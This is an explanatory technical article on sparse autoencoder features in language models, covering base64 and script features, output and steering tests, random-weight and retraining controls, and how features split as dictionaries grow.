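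Other formats need two features that alternate. In names such as ARRAY_MAX_VALUE, feature A/0/207 is on for the capitalised pieces and A/0/358 for the underscores. Features also alternate in scripts such as Tamil, where the tokenizer usually splits each character into two tokens. After the first token, the next one should finish the character, and after the second, it should start a new character. A single feature that raised the same scores at both points would therefore often favour the wrong tokens.

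| Text | Feature is on for | Feature favours |
|---|---|---|
| Base64 | Base64 fragments | More base64 fragments |
| Tamil | First part of a character | Second part |
| Tamil | Second part of a character | First part of the next one |
| Chinese | First part of a split character | Second part |
| Chinese | Second part, or a whole character | First part of the next one, or a whole character |

Chinese is more complicated because many common characters have their own tokens while others are split across tokens. After a whole character or the second half of a split one, the next token starts a new character, and one feature covers both cases.

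Bricken and colleagues compare these systems to finite state automata, simple machines that move between a fixed set of states. They point out that the model learned to predict the next token in existing text, and the loops follow from regularities in that text. The model didn't learn these features so that they would work together. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model on text it has written itself, might produce features that are adapted to each other.

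The loops complicate the pinning test because, after a few tokens of base64, the text alone may be enough to keep the model writing base64. The first sampled token is therefore better evidence of the pinned feature's effect than the fiftieth. Split characters also complicate the test. The Arabic feature favours D8 and D9, which begin a letter, but the model then has to choose a suitable second byte while the pinned feature still favours a new letter. Readable Arabic in a pinned sample would therefore also depend on other features, such as A/1/3399, which activates on first bytes.

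### Why one layer is a special case

In the one-layer model, the MLP block feeds almost directly into the logits, so a feature's logit weights describe nearly all of its effect. Because no attention block follows the MLP, a feature active at one token can influence only the prediction made at that token.

Some readers of the study objected that this makes the results less impressive, because an SAE trained on activations so close to the output is more or less decomposing changes to the logits. On this view, the base64 feature is a direction that raises the scores of tokens such as "zf" and "mF", and it is active in base64 because the model needs to raise those scores there. This makes some token-in-context features less strange. A/0/341 responds most to "the" in mathematical writing, but also to words such as "special" and "this". All of these words often come before a mathematical noun phrase,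 and the feature raises the scores of words such as "denominator", so it looks tidier as a predictor of outputs than as a detector of inputs.

Bricken and colleagues accept that a feature can be described both as a response to an input and as an action on the output. But the objection weakens the claim that sensible logit weights are independent confirmation. If the model predicts base64 well, its average activations in base64 text presumably favour base64 tokens. Any feature whose direction is close to that average will also have sensible logit weights, even if it covers an arbitrary half of the format. The weights are good evidence that the model treats base64 differently from other text, but weaker evidence that it divides base64 the way the dictionary does. A specific difference between two features' weights, such as the digit feature's much lower scores for digits, is more informative.

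Researchers have found similar, interpretable features in the middle layers of deeper models, where a feature's direction does not correspond closely to a change in the logits, so such features aren't just a product of the last layer. The output tests may not carry over to these models, though, because later layers can transform a feature's effect, cancel it, or use attention to carry it to other tokens. Even the assumption that a stronger activation has a larger effect is only certain for very small activations, as Bricken and colleagues note.

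### Tests in deeper models

A common shortcut in deep models is the logit lens, which applies the final normalisation and unembedding directly to a feature's direction and skips all the layers in between. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, tested how well this predicts a feature's real effect in two Gemma 2 models, with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. They sampled 100 features from each layer and gave each one two scores based on its 20 highest logit-lens tokens:

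- The input score is the share of the tokens activating the feature most strongly that are also on this list.
- The output score pins the feature high after the words "In my experience," and measures how much probability the best-placed token on the list gains.

Few features had both high input scores and high output scores. Features in the first half of the model tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero, and those in the last third tended to have the reverse. One layer-8 feature activates on the word "primary", and its token list is full of variants of that word, so it looks convincing by the standards of a one-layer model. But when the team pinned it at a moderate value, the model wrote an ordinary sentence about a teacher, and when they pinned it higher, the model repeated "school", as though continuing from "primary". The feature apparently signals to later layers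 that the current word is "primary" but doesn't promote that word as the next one.

When Arad and colleagues kept only features with output scores of at least 0.9, generated text contained about twice as many of the listed tokens. That comparison is partly circular, because the same token list is used to calculate the output score and to measure success. On a separate benchmark for the 9-billion-parameter model, filtering raised their results from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20, but only from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31. The two- to threefold improvement they claim is relative to lower scores that the benchmark's creators had reported.

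Pinning can also fail on a feature that does affect the output. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) first discarded features that barely changed the output at a reference strength, then pinned the rest at a range of strengths. In a 9-billion-parameter model, 2.7% of features at layer 20 did not respond sufficiently at any strength in the range, compared with 46% at layer 36. This may be partly because related features produce an effect together. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that choosing features only by how well their activations track a behaviour gives weaker control than is possible, and that including related split features can help.

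Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, describe features using only weights. They compare a feature's encoder weights with the model's token embeddings to see which tokens should activate it. They compare its direction with the unembedding to see which tokens it should favour, and with the query and key weights of the next attention layer. Roughly, a query determines what a token looks for in earlier text, and a key determines which later tokens will attend to it. A format feature could therefore affect the model through attention without directly favouring any token.

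A feature counts as semantic here if its top tokens are spelled similarly, have similar embeddings, and stand out clearly from the rest. By the output test, 24% of features in the smaller Gemma 2 model and 26% in the larger one are semantic. These shares depend heavily on the chosen cutoffs, and stricter or looser ones move the larger model's share anywhere from 10% to 50%. The pattern across layers is more stable. In Llama 3.1 8B, features that match input tokens are common in early layers and soon disappear, while features that promote output tokens rise from almost none to more than half.

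Liu and Deng then checked these predictions by ablation. They took up to 100 semantic features from each of 16 layers across Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and paired each with a non-semantic feature that was active at the same token and had a direction of nearly the same length. Removing the semantic feature changed the logit of its own top token more in 88% to 100% of pairs. The median change was between 0.8 and 7.1, compared with at most 0.13 for the comparison features. The comparison isn't quite fair, because they matched the lengths of the directions but not the activations. They ran the test on the text that activates the semantic feature most, where its partner may be only weakly active.

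Similar ablations supported the attention results. Removing a feature with a focused query typically changed the predicted attention pattern about 100 times as much as removing its partner. But the method covers only the next layer, and feature splitting lowers its scores. If two features each carry half of a direction that one feature used to carry, each gets half the raw attention score, and both may fall below the cutoff even though the model's computation is the same.

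These scores suit features for a word better than features for a format. The fragments "zf", "mF" and "Gp" share no characters at the same positions, so their spelling similarity is zero, and a base64 feature with top tokens like these would probably not count as semantic. Such a feature could also score poorly on the output score of Arad and colleagues. If pinning it made the model write perfect base64, with the probability spread evenly over 1,000 fragments, no fragment would have a probability above 0.001. A threshold of 0.01, which removed about 60% of the features in their sample, would remove this one too. For a format feature in a deep model, it would make more sense to pin the feature and run the generated text through the format's proxy, and also to ablate the feature and average the change in loss over many passages in the format.

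## Checking features against random weights and repeated training

A feature might be active on base64 because the model learned to recognise base64, or because base64 looks so unlike other text that any network, trained or not, would respond to it unusually. Either is possible because the activations an SAE learns from depend on both the statistics of the text and what the model does to it. Besides testing a feature's effects on the output, researchers can run two controls. They can replace the trained model with an untrained one, or repeat the training and see whether the same features come back.

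### A model with shuffled weights

Bricken and colleagues took their trained one-layer model, shuffled the entries within each weight matrix, and trained an SAE on the result. Shuffling keeps the numbers in each matrix but destroys whatever their arrangement encoded. Many of the new features responded to a single token, such as "span", "file", "nature" or the full stop. Some others responded to seemingly arbitrary parts of a recognisable context, such as code or LaTeX (a typesetting language common in scientific papers), and the team couldn't find explanations for them that made much sense. They concluded that training gives the activations a richer structure than the distribution of tokens alone does.

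The single-token features are expected because a shuffled model still represents each token in its vocabulary by a fixed list of numbers, which is the same every time "span" enters the network. The code features probably have a similar origin. An attention block with random weights still mixes information from earlier tokens into the current position, and code is full of brackets, underscores and indentation. After a few lines of code, the mixture will differ from the mixture in prose, even though the network hasn't learned what code is.

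So a feature that is active on code is not, by itself, evidence that the model learned anything about code. High specificity isn't conclusive either, because an untrained network could easily have a feature for the token "AGT", and most of the text that activated it would be DNA. The shuffled model seems to have lacked features that cover a format consistently across many different tokens, as the DNA feature in A/1 does. That is the team's own reading of the examples, which they invite readers to check. Running the DNA and Arabic proxies over the shuffled model's dictionary would give figures to compare with the 0.80 and 0.74 from the trained model's dictionary.

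### Random transformers of ordinary size

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the same control to Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on the residual stream, the list of numbers at each token that every layer reads and adds to. These were TopK SAEs, which have no L1 penalty and instead keep only the k largest feature activations at each token (here 32). The team compared five versions of each model:

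- the ordinary trained model
- "step 0", the same model before any training
- a model whose weights they redrew at random, matching the mean and variance of each trained matrix
- the same, but with the trained token embeddings and unembedding left in place
- a noise control, which keeps all the trained weights but represents each token by a new random vector every time it occurs

A language model, Llama 3.1 70B, wrote an explanation for each of 100 features from each SAE. It then used each explanation to judge whether the highlighted tokens in other examples activated the feature. The score is the probability that a correctly highlighted example ranks above an incorrectly highlighted one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 1.

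The random networks were far closer to the trained models than to the noise control on this measure. Heap and colleagues present the main results as curves but also publish scores for randomly chosen features in the largest model, two from every fourth layer. The table averages the scores of the ten features from layers 0 to 16.

| Version of Pythia 6.9B | Mean score | Range | Mean token entropy |
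|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.92 | 0.80 to 0.99 | 0.21 |
| Random, trained embeddings kept | 0.83 | 0.62 to 0.97 | 0.14 |
| Noise control | 0.51 | 0.46 to 0.57 | 0.56 |

Ten features are too few to show how large the gap between the first two rows is. The trained model's advantage also isn't uniform, since its six examples from layers 20 to 28 average only 0.75. The noise control is more informative. It keeps all the trained weights, but explanations of its features do no better than guessing, because a token such as "span" gets a different vector each time it appears. Giving each token a consistent vector is apparently enough to produce features that are easy to explain, even in an untrained model.

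Heap and colleagues suspected that the random networks' features were simpler, and used token entropy as a rough measure of abstractness. For each feature, they took its strongest examples, added up its activation on each token, and computed the entropy of the resulting distribution. Entropy is zero if all the activation falls on one token and rises as the activation spreads over more. It rose with depth in the trained models but stayed low in the random ones.

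The noise control has the highest entropy, so high entropy alone does not indicate quality. The trained model stands out for features that are spread over many tokens and still easy to explain. One from layer 16 is active on numbers used as identifiers, such as street numbers, and has an entropy of 0.41 and a score of 0.96. A feature from the same layer of the random network scores slightly higher, at 0.97, but its entropy is only 0.001 because it responds to little except the word "record".

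A base64 feature that covers thousands of different fragments would belong with the street numbers. Entropy would be less useful for scripts that the tokenizer splits into bytes. The Hebrew feature A/1/1016 is active on the single byte D7, so its activations alone look just like those of a feature from a random network. Only its effect on the next token suggests otherwise, since it favours bytes that complete a Hebrew letter.

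Why should random networks have such orderly activations in the first place? One possibility is that the token embeddings are already in superposition and the network leaves that structure intact. Suppose an input x is a sum of a few directions:

x = Dz + noise

Here z is a sparse list of properties and the columns of D are their directions. Multiplying by any matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z + W(noise)

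A random network may preserve sparse structure already present in its input. If the input is Dz, where z is a sparse list of coefficients and D contains the corresponding directions, multiplying it by a weight matrix W gives (WD)z. The list z stays the same and only the directions change, even if W is entirely random. Random networks may also create sparse-looking structure themselves. When Heap and colleagues passed Gaussian noise through a random two-layer network, the output was nearly as easy to describe sparsely as the output from structured data. They found some support for both explanations and left open which matters more in transformers.

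In an early version of the study, Heap and colleagues took the results as a sign that SAEs give limited insight into a model's computations. In the latest version, they claim only that high average explanation scores don't prove that an SAE has found anything the model learned, and they say explicitly that SAEs may still find meaningful features in trained models. This narrower claim fits the evidence better, since the experiment compares averages over features and the entropy results do separate trained networks from those with random weights.

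*SAEBench* (2025), a collection of tests for SAEs, includes a smaller comparison on layer 10 of Pythia 1B. Probes that read the residual stream directly were 94% accurate on the trained model and 84% accurate on the untrained one, so a search for context neurons like that of Gurnee and colleagues also needs an untrained baseline. SAEs from the trained model did better on most of the supervised tests. SAEs from the untrained model scored higher only on a test of whether disrupting one category leaves classifiers for other categories unaffected.

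### A random dictionary on a trained model

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) left the language model unchanged and randomized part of the SAE instead. One version fixed the decoder directions at random values, and another fixed the encoder weights at random values. A third let the decoder directions train but kept each one's cosine similarity to its random starting point at 0.8 or above.

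On Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, these constrained SAEs did about as well as normal ones. They scored 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing with a few features, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing the model's behaviour. The editing result matters most here, because it means that even a causal effect doesn't show that the model itself uses a feature's direction. However, the third version is only partly random, because a cosine of 0.8 leaves 36% of a direction's squared length for training to set.

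Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial data from 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real text, four types of SAE all explained 71% of the variance. Three recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. The directions the SAEs found were almost all among the most common. Formats such as base64 and DNA are rare in most text, so good overall reconstruction is weak evidence that the dictionary represents them correctly.

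### Two copies of the one-layer model

The second control is to check whether a feature reappears when training is repeated. Bricken and colleagues did this with models A and B, whose SAEs they had trained on different tokens. They recorded activations on the same 41 million tokens and, for each format feature in A/1, looked for the feature in B/1 whose activations correlated with it most. They compared activations because feature directions aren't comparable between the two models; neuron 40 in A, for example, has no particular relation to neuron 40 in B.

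| Format | Feature in A/1 | Best match in B/1 | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic script | A/1/3450 | B/1/1334 | 0.91 |
| DNA | A/1/2937 | B/1/3680 | 0.92 |
| Base64 | A/1/2357 | B/1/2165 | 0.85 |
| Hebrew script | A/1/416 | B/1/1901 | 0.92 |

These correlations are much higher than those between the features and their proxies. For base64, A/1/2357 has a correlation of only 0.38 with the proxy formula meant to describe it, far lower than its correlation with its counterpart in another model. This supports the team's view that the base64 proxy was too broad. It also means that the feature's gaps are mostly not due to chance in one training run.

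The format features replicate better than most. Over the whole dictionary, the median correlation between a feature and its best match in the other model is 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons, although each feature had eight times as many candidates to match. Bricken and colleagues suggest that a feature might have no close match because the two dictionaries split a broader feature differently, or because the two models learned different things.

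Features that are active on similar text don't necessarily have similar effects on the model's output. The logit weights of the two Arabic features have a correlation of only 0.23. Both features raise the scores of Arabic tokens, but these are a small part of the vocabulary, and the weights for other tokens look like unrelated noise.

An extreme case is a pair of features for "pone", an abbreviation for the journal PLOS ONE in citations. Their activations have a correlation of 0.98, but their logit weights are negatively correlated. The full stop that follows "pone" is the only token with a high weight in both. When the team instead compared features by their estimated effect on the actual next token, features that were active in the same places also tended to help with the same predictions.

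### Retraining only the dictionary

Later studies kept the language model fixed and changed only the SAE's random seed. The results are often worse, even though this should be an easier test because there is only one set of activations to describe.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs on one MLP block of Pythia 160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. They used the Hungarian algorithm to pair each feature in one dictionary with a different feature in the other so that average similarity was as high as possible. They counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder weights and matching by decoder directions gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases. Only 42% of features were shared. With nine SAEs, about 35% of the features in each appeared in none of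 the others.

Other researchers have obtained very different figures.

| Study | Model and dictionary | What counts as a match | Share that recur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia 160M, 32,768 features | One-to-one, encoder and decoder both at least 0.7 | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B, 131,072 features | The same | 30% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, 16,384 features | Any decoder direction at least 0.7 | About 75% on average |
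| *How Pruning Reshapes Features* | Gemma 3 and Llama models, 8 features per dimension | Each is the other's nearest, at least 0.7 | 1.1% to 3.9% |

The last row comes from *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026), and its range includes models with some of their weights removed. The GPT-2 figure comes from *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026). Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues trained 96 SAEs and counted how often each feature of one SAE reappeared in the other 95.

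Counting rules explain only part of the spread. Gerasimov and colleagues got almost the same set of matched features when they switched to one-to-one matching, and Paulo and Belrose found that the matching method made little difference. Training choices matter more. Paulo and Belrose found that overlap falls as dictionaries get larger and rises with longer training, and that SAEs with an L1 penalty agree more than TopK ones. Earlier work on GPT-2 with smaller L1 dictionaries found that over 90% of features recurred. Run A/1 is also a small L1 dictionary, so conditions favoured the replication of its format features. A base64 feature in a TopK dictionary of 131,072 features might not recur as reliably.

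A feature that doesn't recur across training runs can still make sense to a reader. Paulo and Belrose found one that responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scored 0.87 out of 1. They concluded that a dictionary is a useful way of dividing up the activations, rather than a complete list of the features a model uses. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also states in its subtitle that good performance doesn't guarantee agreement.

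Gerasimov and colleagues found that most features recurred in nearly every training run, a smaller group recurred in almost none, and few were in between. The stable features, those that recurred, were active on 0.44% of tokens on average, and the unstable ones on 0.18%. Automatic explanations of the unstable features mentioned substrings 39% of the time, compared with 11% for stable ones. Removing unstable features also harmed the model's predictions much less, even though the team removed four of them for every stable one to make up for their lower frequency.

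Together, the unstable features occupied much the same region of activation space in every run, so they were not simply noise. Similarly, two people can draw pairs of perpendicular axes that point in different directions on a flat sheet of paper, and both pairs will describe the same sheet. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this effect with artificial data, in which SAEs recovered the correct region but not the individual directions inside it.

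Format features could be stable or unstable. A feature for base64 as a whole seems likely to be stable, because base64 is a broad context that a model can recognise from many different tokens. A feature for a few fragments inside base64 would be rare and depend on spelling, like many of the unstable features. Two runs might therefore produce features that cover the same base64 region of activation space but divide it differently.

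### What agreement can and cannot rule out

If a feature from model A also appears in model B, it can't be explained entirely by A's initial weights or by the particular tokens A's SAE was trained on. But the two models have the same architecture, tokenizer and training text, and their dictionaries come from the same method and settings. Any of these shared factors could produce a match.

Shared data alone can make features from different runs correlate. If two models with shuffled weights each had a feature for the token "span", both features would be on for nearly every "span" and off elsewhere. Their activations could correlate almost perfectly, although neither model had learned anything. A high correlation between runs therefore can't replace the random-weight control. That control can show that training was necessary for a feature to appear, but not that the SAE has correctly described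 what the model learned.

Training both dictionaries with the same method can also make their agreement misleading. If the sparsity penalty favours splitting a broad feature along some line, both dictionaries will probably split it that way, and the artifact will replicate. Bricken and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but say that if their features do come from the dictionary method, they at least come from it in some consistent way.

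Researchers found a base64 neuron in the earlier SoLU model without using an SAE. That model had a different activation function and somewhat different training data. Dictionary learning can't have caused the neuron, so it is hard to argue that the broad base64 feature is purely a product of the SAE. The neuron isn't evidence for the narrower base64 features in larger dictionaries.

The Anthropic team found the base64 feature so regularly that they used its presence to check whether a new SAE was working. This check could make the feature look more universal than it is, if they treated runs without it as faulty and fixed or discarded them.

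A feature's failure to replicate is also ambiguous. The feature may have been an accident of one run, or the second dictionary may have described the same activity with different features. Searching for the single best match would miss the second possibility, but comparing the regions that groups of features span, as Gerasimov and colleagues did, can help to tell the two apart.

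## How one base64 feature becomes three and then many

Bricken and colleagues trained the SAEs in runs A/0, A/1 and A/2 on the same language model, with the same L1 coefficient. They changed only the dictionary size, from 512 features to 4,096 to 16,384. Any difference in how the runs represent base64 must therefore come from the SAEs.

A/0 has one base64 feature, which seems to activate on every token of an encoded string. A/1 has three, which together seem to cover the tokens that activate the A/0 feature. A/2 has "many more", but the study doesn't give an exact number.

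| Feature | Features in the dictionary | Active on |
|---|---|---|
| A/0/45 | 512 | All tokens in base64 strings |
| A/1/2357 | 4,096 | Mainly letters in base64 |
| A/1/2364 | 4,096 | Mainly digits in base64 |
| A/1/1544 | 4,096 | Base64 that encodes ASCII text |

The three base64 features in A/1 looked like a fault at first. They seemed redundant because all three raise the scores of plausible base64 fragments such as "zf", "mF" and "Gp". The best-studied one, A/1/2357, also had unexplained gaps in where it fired.

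### Single digits

A/1/2357 and A/1/2364 favour largely the same tokens, with one clear exception. The digit feature, A/1/2364, has much lower logit weights for digits.

Bricken and colleagues attribute this to the tokenizer, which joins adjacent digits. If the current token is just "8", the next character can't be another digit, because the two would have formed a single token. This holds even in random base64, where each character is independent of the one before it.

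A calculation that isn't in the study shows how much this could lower a model's loss. If the only information is that the text is random base64, the best prediction gives each possible next character a probability of 1/64, for a loss of ln 64, or about 4.16. After a lone digit, the model can rule out the ten digits and give each of the other 54 characters a probability of 1/54, which lowers the loss by about 0.17. This saving is small but comes up often, because roughly one character in nine is a lone digit (10/64 × 54/64 × 54/64).

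This tokenizer effect also occurs outside base64. A lone "7" in a date can't be followed by a separate "8" either, and a model can learn that rule without its MLP block, through the direct path from the current token to the logits. So the rule alone doesn't explain why MLP activations differ between digits and letters in base64. Perhaps the MLP's general response to base64 raises the scores of digits along with those of other tokens, and the model predicts better if it suppresses that part of the response after a lone digit.

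The split also changes how base64 features activate in sequence as the model generates text. In A/0, the base64 feature raises the probability of tokens that keep it active. In A/1, a lone digit activates A/1/2364, which raises the probability of letters. A letter then activates A/1/2357, which can lead to either letters or digits.

### Base64 that encodes text

The third feature, A/1/1544, was active on some base64 strings but not on others that looked much the same, with no obvious rule. The first clue was its strong response to the token "ICAgICAg", which is six spaces in base64. That suggested it might respond to strings that encode readable text, so the team decoded the strings that activated each feature most.

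Decoding an excerpt is awkward because base64 works in groups of four characters, and an excerpt can begin anywhere in a group. For example, "Cat and a" becomes "Q2F0IGFuZCBh". If an excerpt omits the first character and reads "2F0IGFuZCBh", the first complete group might start at any of the excerpt's first four characters.

| Characters skipped | First two groups | Decoded bytes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
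| 0 | 2F0I GFuZ | 216, 93, 8, 24, 91, 153 | Not ASCII |
| 1 | F0IG FuZC | 23, 66, 6, 22, 230, 66 | Not ASCII |
| 2 | 0IGF uZCB | 208, 129, 133, 185, 144, 129 | Not ASCII |
| 3 | IGFu ZCBh | 32, 97, 110, 100, 32, 97 | " and a" |

Only the last alignment produces text. Bricken and colleagues automated this kind of search by picking the substring from each example that decoded to the most printable ASCII characters. The top examples for A/1/1544 contained substrings that decode as ASCII, but none of the top examples for A/1/2357 or A/1/2364 did.

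A search for the best substring will sometimes find text by luck. Of the 256 possible bytes, 95 are printable ASCII characters, so a random group of four base64 characters decodes to three printable ones about one time in 20. A random string of 100 characters would contain about five such groups if every starting point counted. Longer matches are much better evidence, since four random groups in a row would all be printable only about once in 150,000 tries. The comparison with the other two features also helps, because a search that was too lenient should have found text in their examples too.

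The evidence for A/1/1544 is weaker than for the digit feature. It comes from top examples, which can make a feature look more specific than it is. The study doesn't report the share of encoded text on which A/1/1544 is active, or identify any tokens that it favours more than the other two features do.

### Recognising ASCII without decoding

Bricken and colleagues don't explain how a one-layer model could distinguish encoded text from encoded random bytes, but the arithmetic of the encoding shows that the information needed to do so is available without decoding.

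Every ASCII byte starts with a zero bit, so bits 1, 9 and 17 are all zero in a 24-bit group that encodes ASCII text. These bits fall at different positions in the group's first three characters, so they restrict all three characters, not just the first.

| Character in the group | Bits it holds | Bit that must be zero | Characters that qualify |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 to 6 | Its first | A–Z, a–f |
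| Second | 7 to 12 | Its third | A–H, Q–X, g–n, w–z, 0–3 |
| Third | 13 to 18 | Its fifth | A, B, E, F, I, J and so on, two of every four |
| Fourth | 19 to 24 | None | All 64 |

"Q2F0", the encoding of "Cat", passes. Its four characters stand for 010000, 110110, 000101 and 110100. The first bit of Q, the third bit of 2 and the fifth bit of F are all zero.

Each condition rules out half the alphabet, so a random group passes all three one time in eight. Two random groups in a row pass one time in 64, and four in a row one time in 4,096. In the misaligned excerpt above, "F0IG" passes by chance because it decodes to 23, 66 and 6, which are all ASCII values, although 23 and 6 are unprintable control codes. The next group, "FuZC", fails.

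To use this rule, a model would have to track where each four-character group begins across tokens of different lengths, which is a lot to expect from a single layer. Common fragments are an easier cue when the encoded data is ordinary text. If the first byte of a group is a lowercase letter, the first base64 character must be Y, Z, a, b, c, d or e, and if the byte is a space, the character must be I. Encoded English therefore repeats some fragments far more often than random data would, and a model could learn which ones are common. An extreme case is "ICAgICAg", which encodes six spaces.

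A researcher could distinguish between these explanations by encoding random bytes between 0 and 127. The encoded text would follow the bit rule but contain few of the fragments typical of English or code. If A/1/1544 were active on this text, the model would have to be using something like the bit pattern. If the feature were active only on encoded English and code, familiar fragments would be the more likely explanation.

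### Tracing a split from one dictionary to the next

Features have no labels connecting them across dictionaries. To find out what became of A/0/45, a researcher has to compare it with thousands of features in A/1. Bricken and colleagues mainly compare which tokens activate the features, using a measure called masked cosine similarity:

1. Record the activations of both features on the same text.
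2. Keep only the tokens on which the first feature is active, and compute the cosine similarity between the two lists of activations.
3. Do the same for the tokens on which the second feature is active.
4. Take the larger of the two results, and link the features if it is above about 0.4.

Restricting the comparison to tokens where the narrow feature is on matters because that feature is off for most of the text that activates a broad one. Suppose a base64 feature is on for 1,000 tokens and a digit feature is on for 100 of those, both always at strength 1. Over all tokens, their cosine similarity is 100 / (√1000 × √100), or about 0.32, which is too low for a link. Over just the 100 tokens where the digit feature is on, the base64 feature is also always on, so the similarity is 1.

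The threshold is low enough to link features that overlap only partly. If only 16 of the digit feature's 100 tokens also activated the base64 feature, the similarity on those 100 would already be 16 / (√100 × √16) = 0.4. Bricken and colleagues chose the cutoff to keep the graph small enough to draw but detailed enough to show the splitting, so a link is best treated as a candidate case of splitting. The next step is to check whether at least one of the linked features is active wherever the old one was, and whether they are seldom active elsewhere.

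The method can also miss links. For example, the team found by hand, rather than through cosine similarity, that the single-token feature for "P" splits into several features for "P" in different contexts.

The links between features in different runs don't always form a tree. When the team traced three features for technical writing from A/0 to the larger runs, some features split and others merged. One of the three, A/0/341, responds to "the" in mathematical prose, and its descendants include a feature for "the" in writing about machine learning (A/2/15021). Token-in-context features can therefore form when a single-token feature splits by context, as with "P", or when a format feature splits by token, as base64 does with its digits.

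A second method compares the features' directions, which is possible because all three runs describe the same neurons. Bricken and colleagues plotted the directions from A/0, A/1 and A/2 on a plane using UMAP, which is designed to keep neighbouring points together. The base64 features formed a tight cluster, as did the Arabic ones, so features that respond to similar text also tend to have small angles between their directions.

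Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, link two features if the cosine similarity of their decoder directions is above a threshold, and treat each connected group as a family. In GPT-2 Small, they found that cosine similarity agreed well with similarity of activations for closely aligned features, and it takes less computation. The right threshold depends on the dictionaries, and after exploring the data they chose 0.7 for GPT-2 and 0.4 for Gemma 2 2B. Some features in their larger dictionaries were close to several features in the smaller one, so merging isn't limited to the one-layer model.

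A larger dictionary also has features that did not split from any feature in a smaller one. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) matches every feature in a larger dictionary to its nearest neighbour in a smaller one and reports that some of these pairs have little in common. Counting every pair as a split would therefore mislabel new features.

Leask and colleagues test for this by adding one feature from the larger dictionary to the smaller one and measuring the reconstruction error. If the error falls, the feature supplies something that was missing. If it rises, the smaller dictionary already covered that part of the activations, which is now reconstructed twice. One new feature they found, in a GPT-2 dictionary of 1,536 features, responds to "make sure". The closest directions in a dictionary half the size had a similarity of only about 0.3. Of the 1,536 features,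 657 had no close match in the smaller dictionary.

For base64, adding the digit feature A/1/2364 to A/0 should make reconstruction worse on digits, because A/0/45 is already active on them. Replacing A/0/45 with all three features from A/1 should improve reconstruction. A new feature that improved A/0 without replacing anything would not be a simple split.

The third comparison is between logit weights. A researcher can plot one feature's weights against another's and look for tokens far from the general trend, such as the digits in the plot of A/1/2357 against A/1/2364. Of the mathematical features, A/0/341 gives more weight to general nouns such as "denominator", "remainder" and "theorem", while A/2/15021 gives more weight to "dataset" and "classifier". Activations alone can't show these differences, because two features could divide a format cleanly between them and still have the same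 effect on the next token.

### Why the encoder directions are further apart

In some autoencoders, the encoder matrix is the transpose of the decoder matrix. Bricken and colleagues let the two differ, and found that the encoder weights of the three base64 features are similar to one another, but less similar than their decoder directions.

This is because directions that are good for rebuilding the activations are poor for telling similar features apart. Suppose, for illustration, that the letter and digit features have directions with a cosine similarity of 0.9. A letter that activates the letter feature at strength 5 then produces activations with a component of 4.5 along the digit feature's direction. If the encoder used that direction to detect digits, the digit feature would turn on for letters too. Adding a large negative constant could prevent this, but it would also keep the feature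 off for any digit with a true strength below 4.5.

The SAE can avoid this by tilting the digit feature's encoder weights away from the letter feature's direction, so that letters activate the digit feature less. With a similarity of 0.9, however, the encoder weights would have to be about 2.3 times as long to cancel the overlap completely and still respond to digits at full strength. These longer weights would amplify interference from other features by up to the same factor, so a partial tilt is a reasonable compromise.

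A feature's encoder and decoder weights can differ for features other than base64 too. In Neel Nanda's replication on another one-layer model, the median cosine similarity between the two was only 0.5. The fragments of a split format are most similar in their decoder directions, so those are the best place to start looking for them.

### One DNA feature, several Arabic features

Some formats split at smaller dictionary sizes than others. A/1 has a single feature for DNA, A/1/2937, but at least four for Arabic script: A/1/3450, A/1/3134, A/1/3399 and A/1/1466. Some of these activate on Arabic text where the main Arabic feature doesn't.

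Bricken and colleagues don't say why the DNA feature doesn't split, but the formats differ in how much the best prediction depends on the current token. In Arabic, the best prediction after the first byte of a letter differs from the best one after the second. In base64, it differs after a letter and after a lone digit. In DNA, almost any run of nucleotide letters can usually follow another, so a single set of logit weights works fairly well.

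Frequency is another possible explanation. New features lower an SAE's loss most where they improve the description of many tokens, and the study gives Arabic's share of the training text (0.13%) but not DNA's. Comparing two formats in one dictionary can't separate these causes. It would help to know whether and at what dictionary size the DNA feature splits, and whether the resulting features favour different tokens.

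### An ideal set of features

To explain the splitting, Bricken and colleagues conjecture that dictionary learning would find an ideal set of features if it had unlimited room. The model places related features from this set in nearly the same direction, in very tight superposition. A small dictionary can't include them all, so one of its features covers several of them. On this view, A/0/45 is a blurred version of A/1/2357, A/1/2364 and A/1/1544, and those are probably blurred versions of the finer features in A/2.

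The related features would lie close together because they do similar things. The digit feature and the letter feature both have to raise the scores of base64 fragments, so the model benefits from giving them similar neuron activations. In earlier theoretical work, Anthropic researchers had pictured features as repelling one another and spreading out roughly evenly. After seeing the clusters, the team came to think this picture was missing something.

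If the conjecture is right, the exact size of a dictionary matters less than it might seem. A small dictionary would summarize the model, and a larger one would add detail. This also suggests finding a broad feature in a small dictionary and then seeing how larger ones divide it, as the team did for base64. They found the distinction between encoded text and other base64 this way, without having set out to look for it.

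Bricken and colleagues are not certain that the ideal set of features is finite. They suggest that some features may be continuous families, which an SAE could split into any number of pieces. In that case, there would be no correct number of base64 features.

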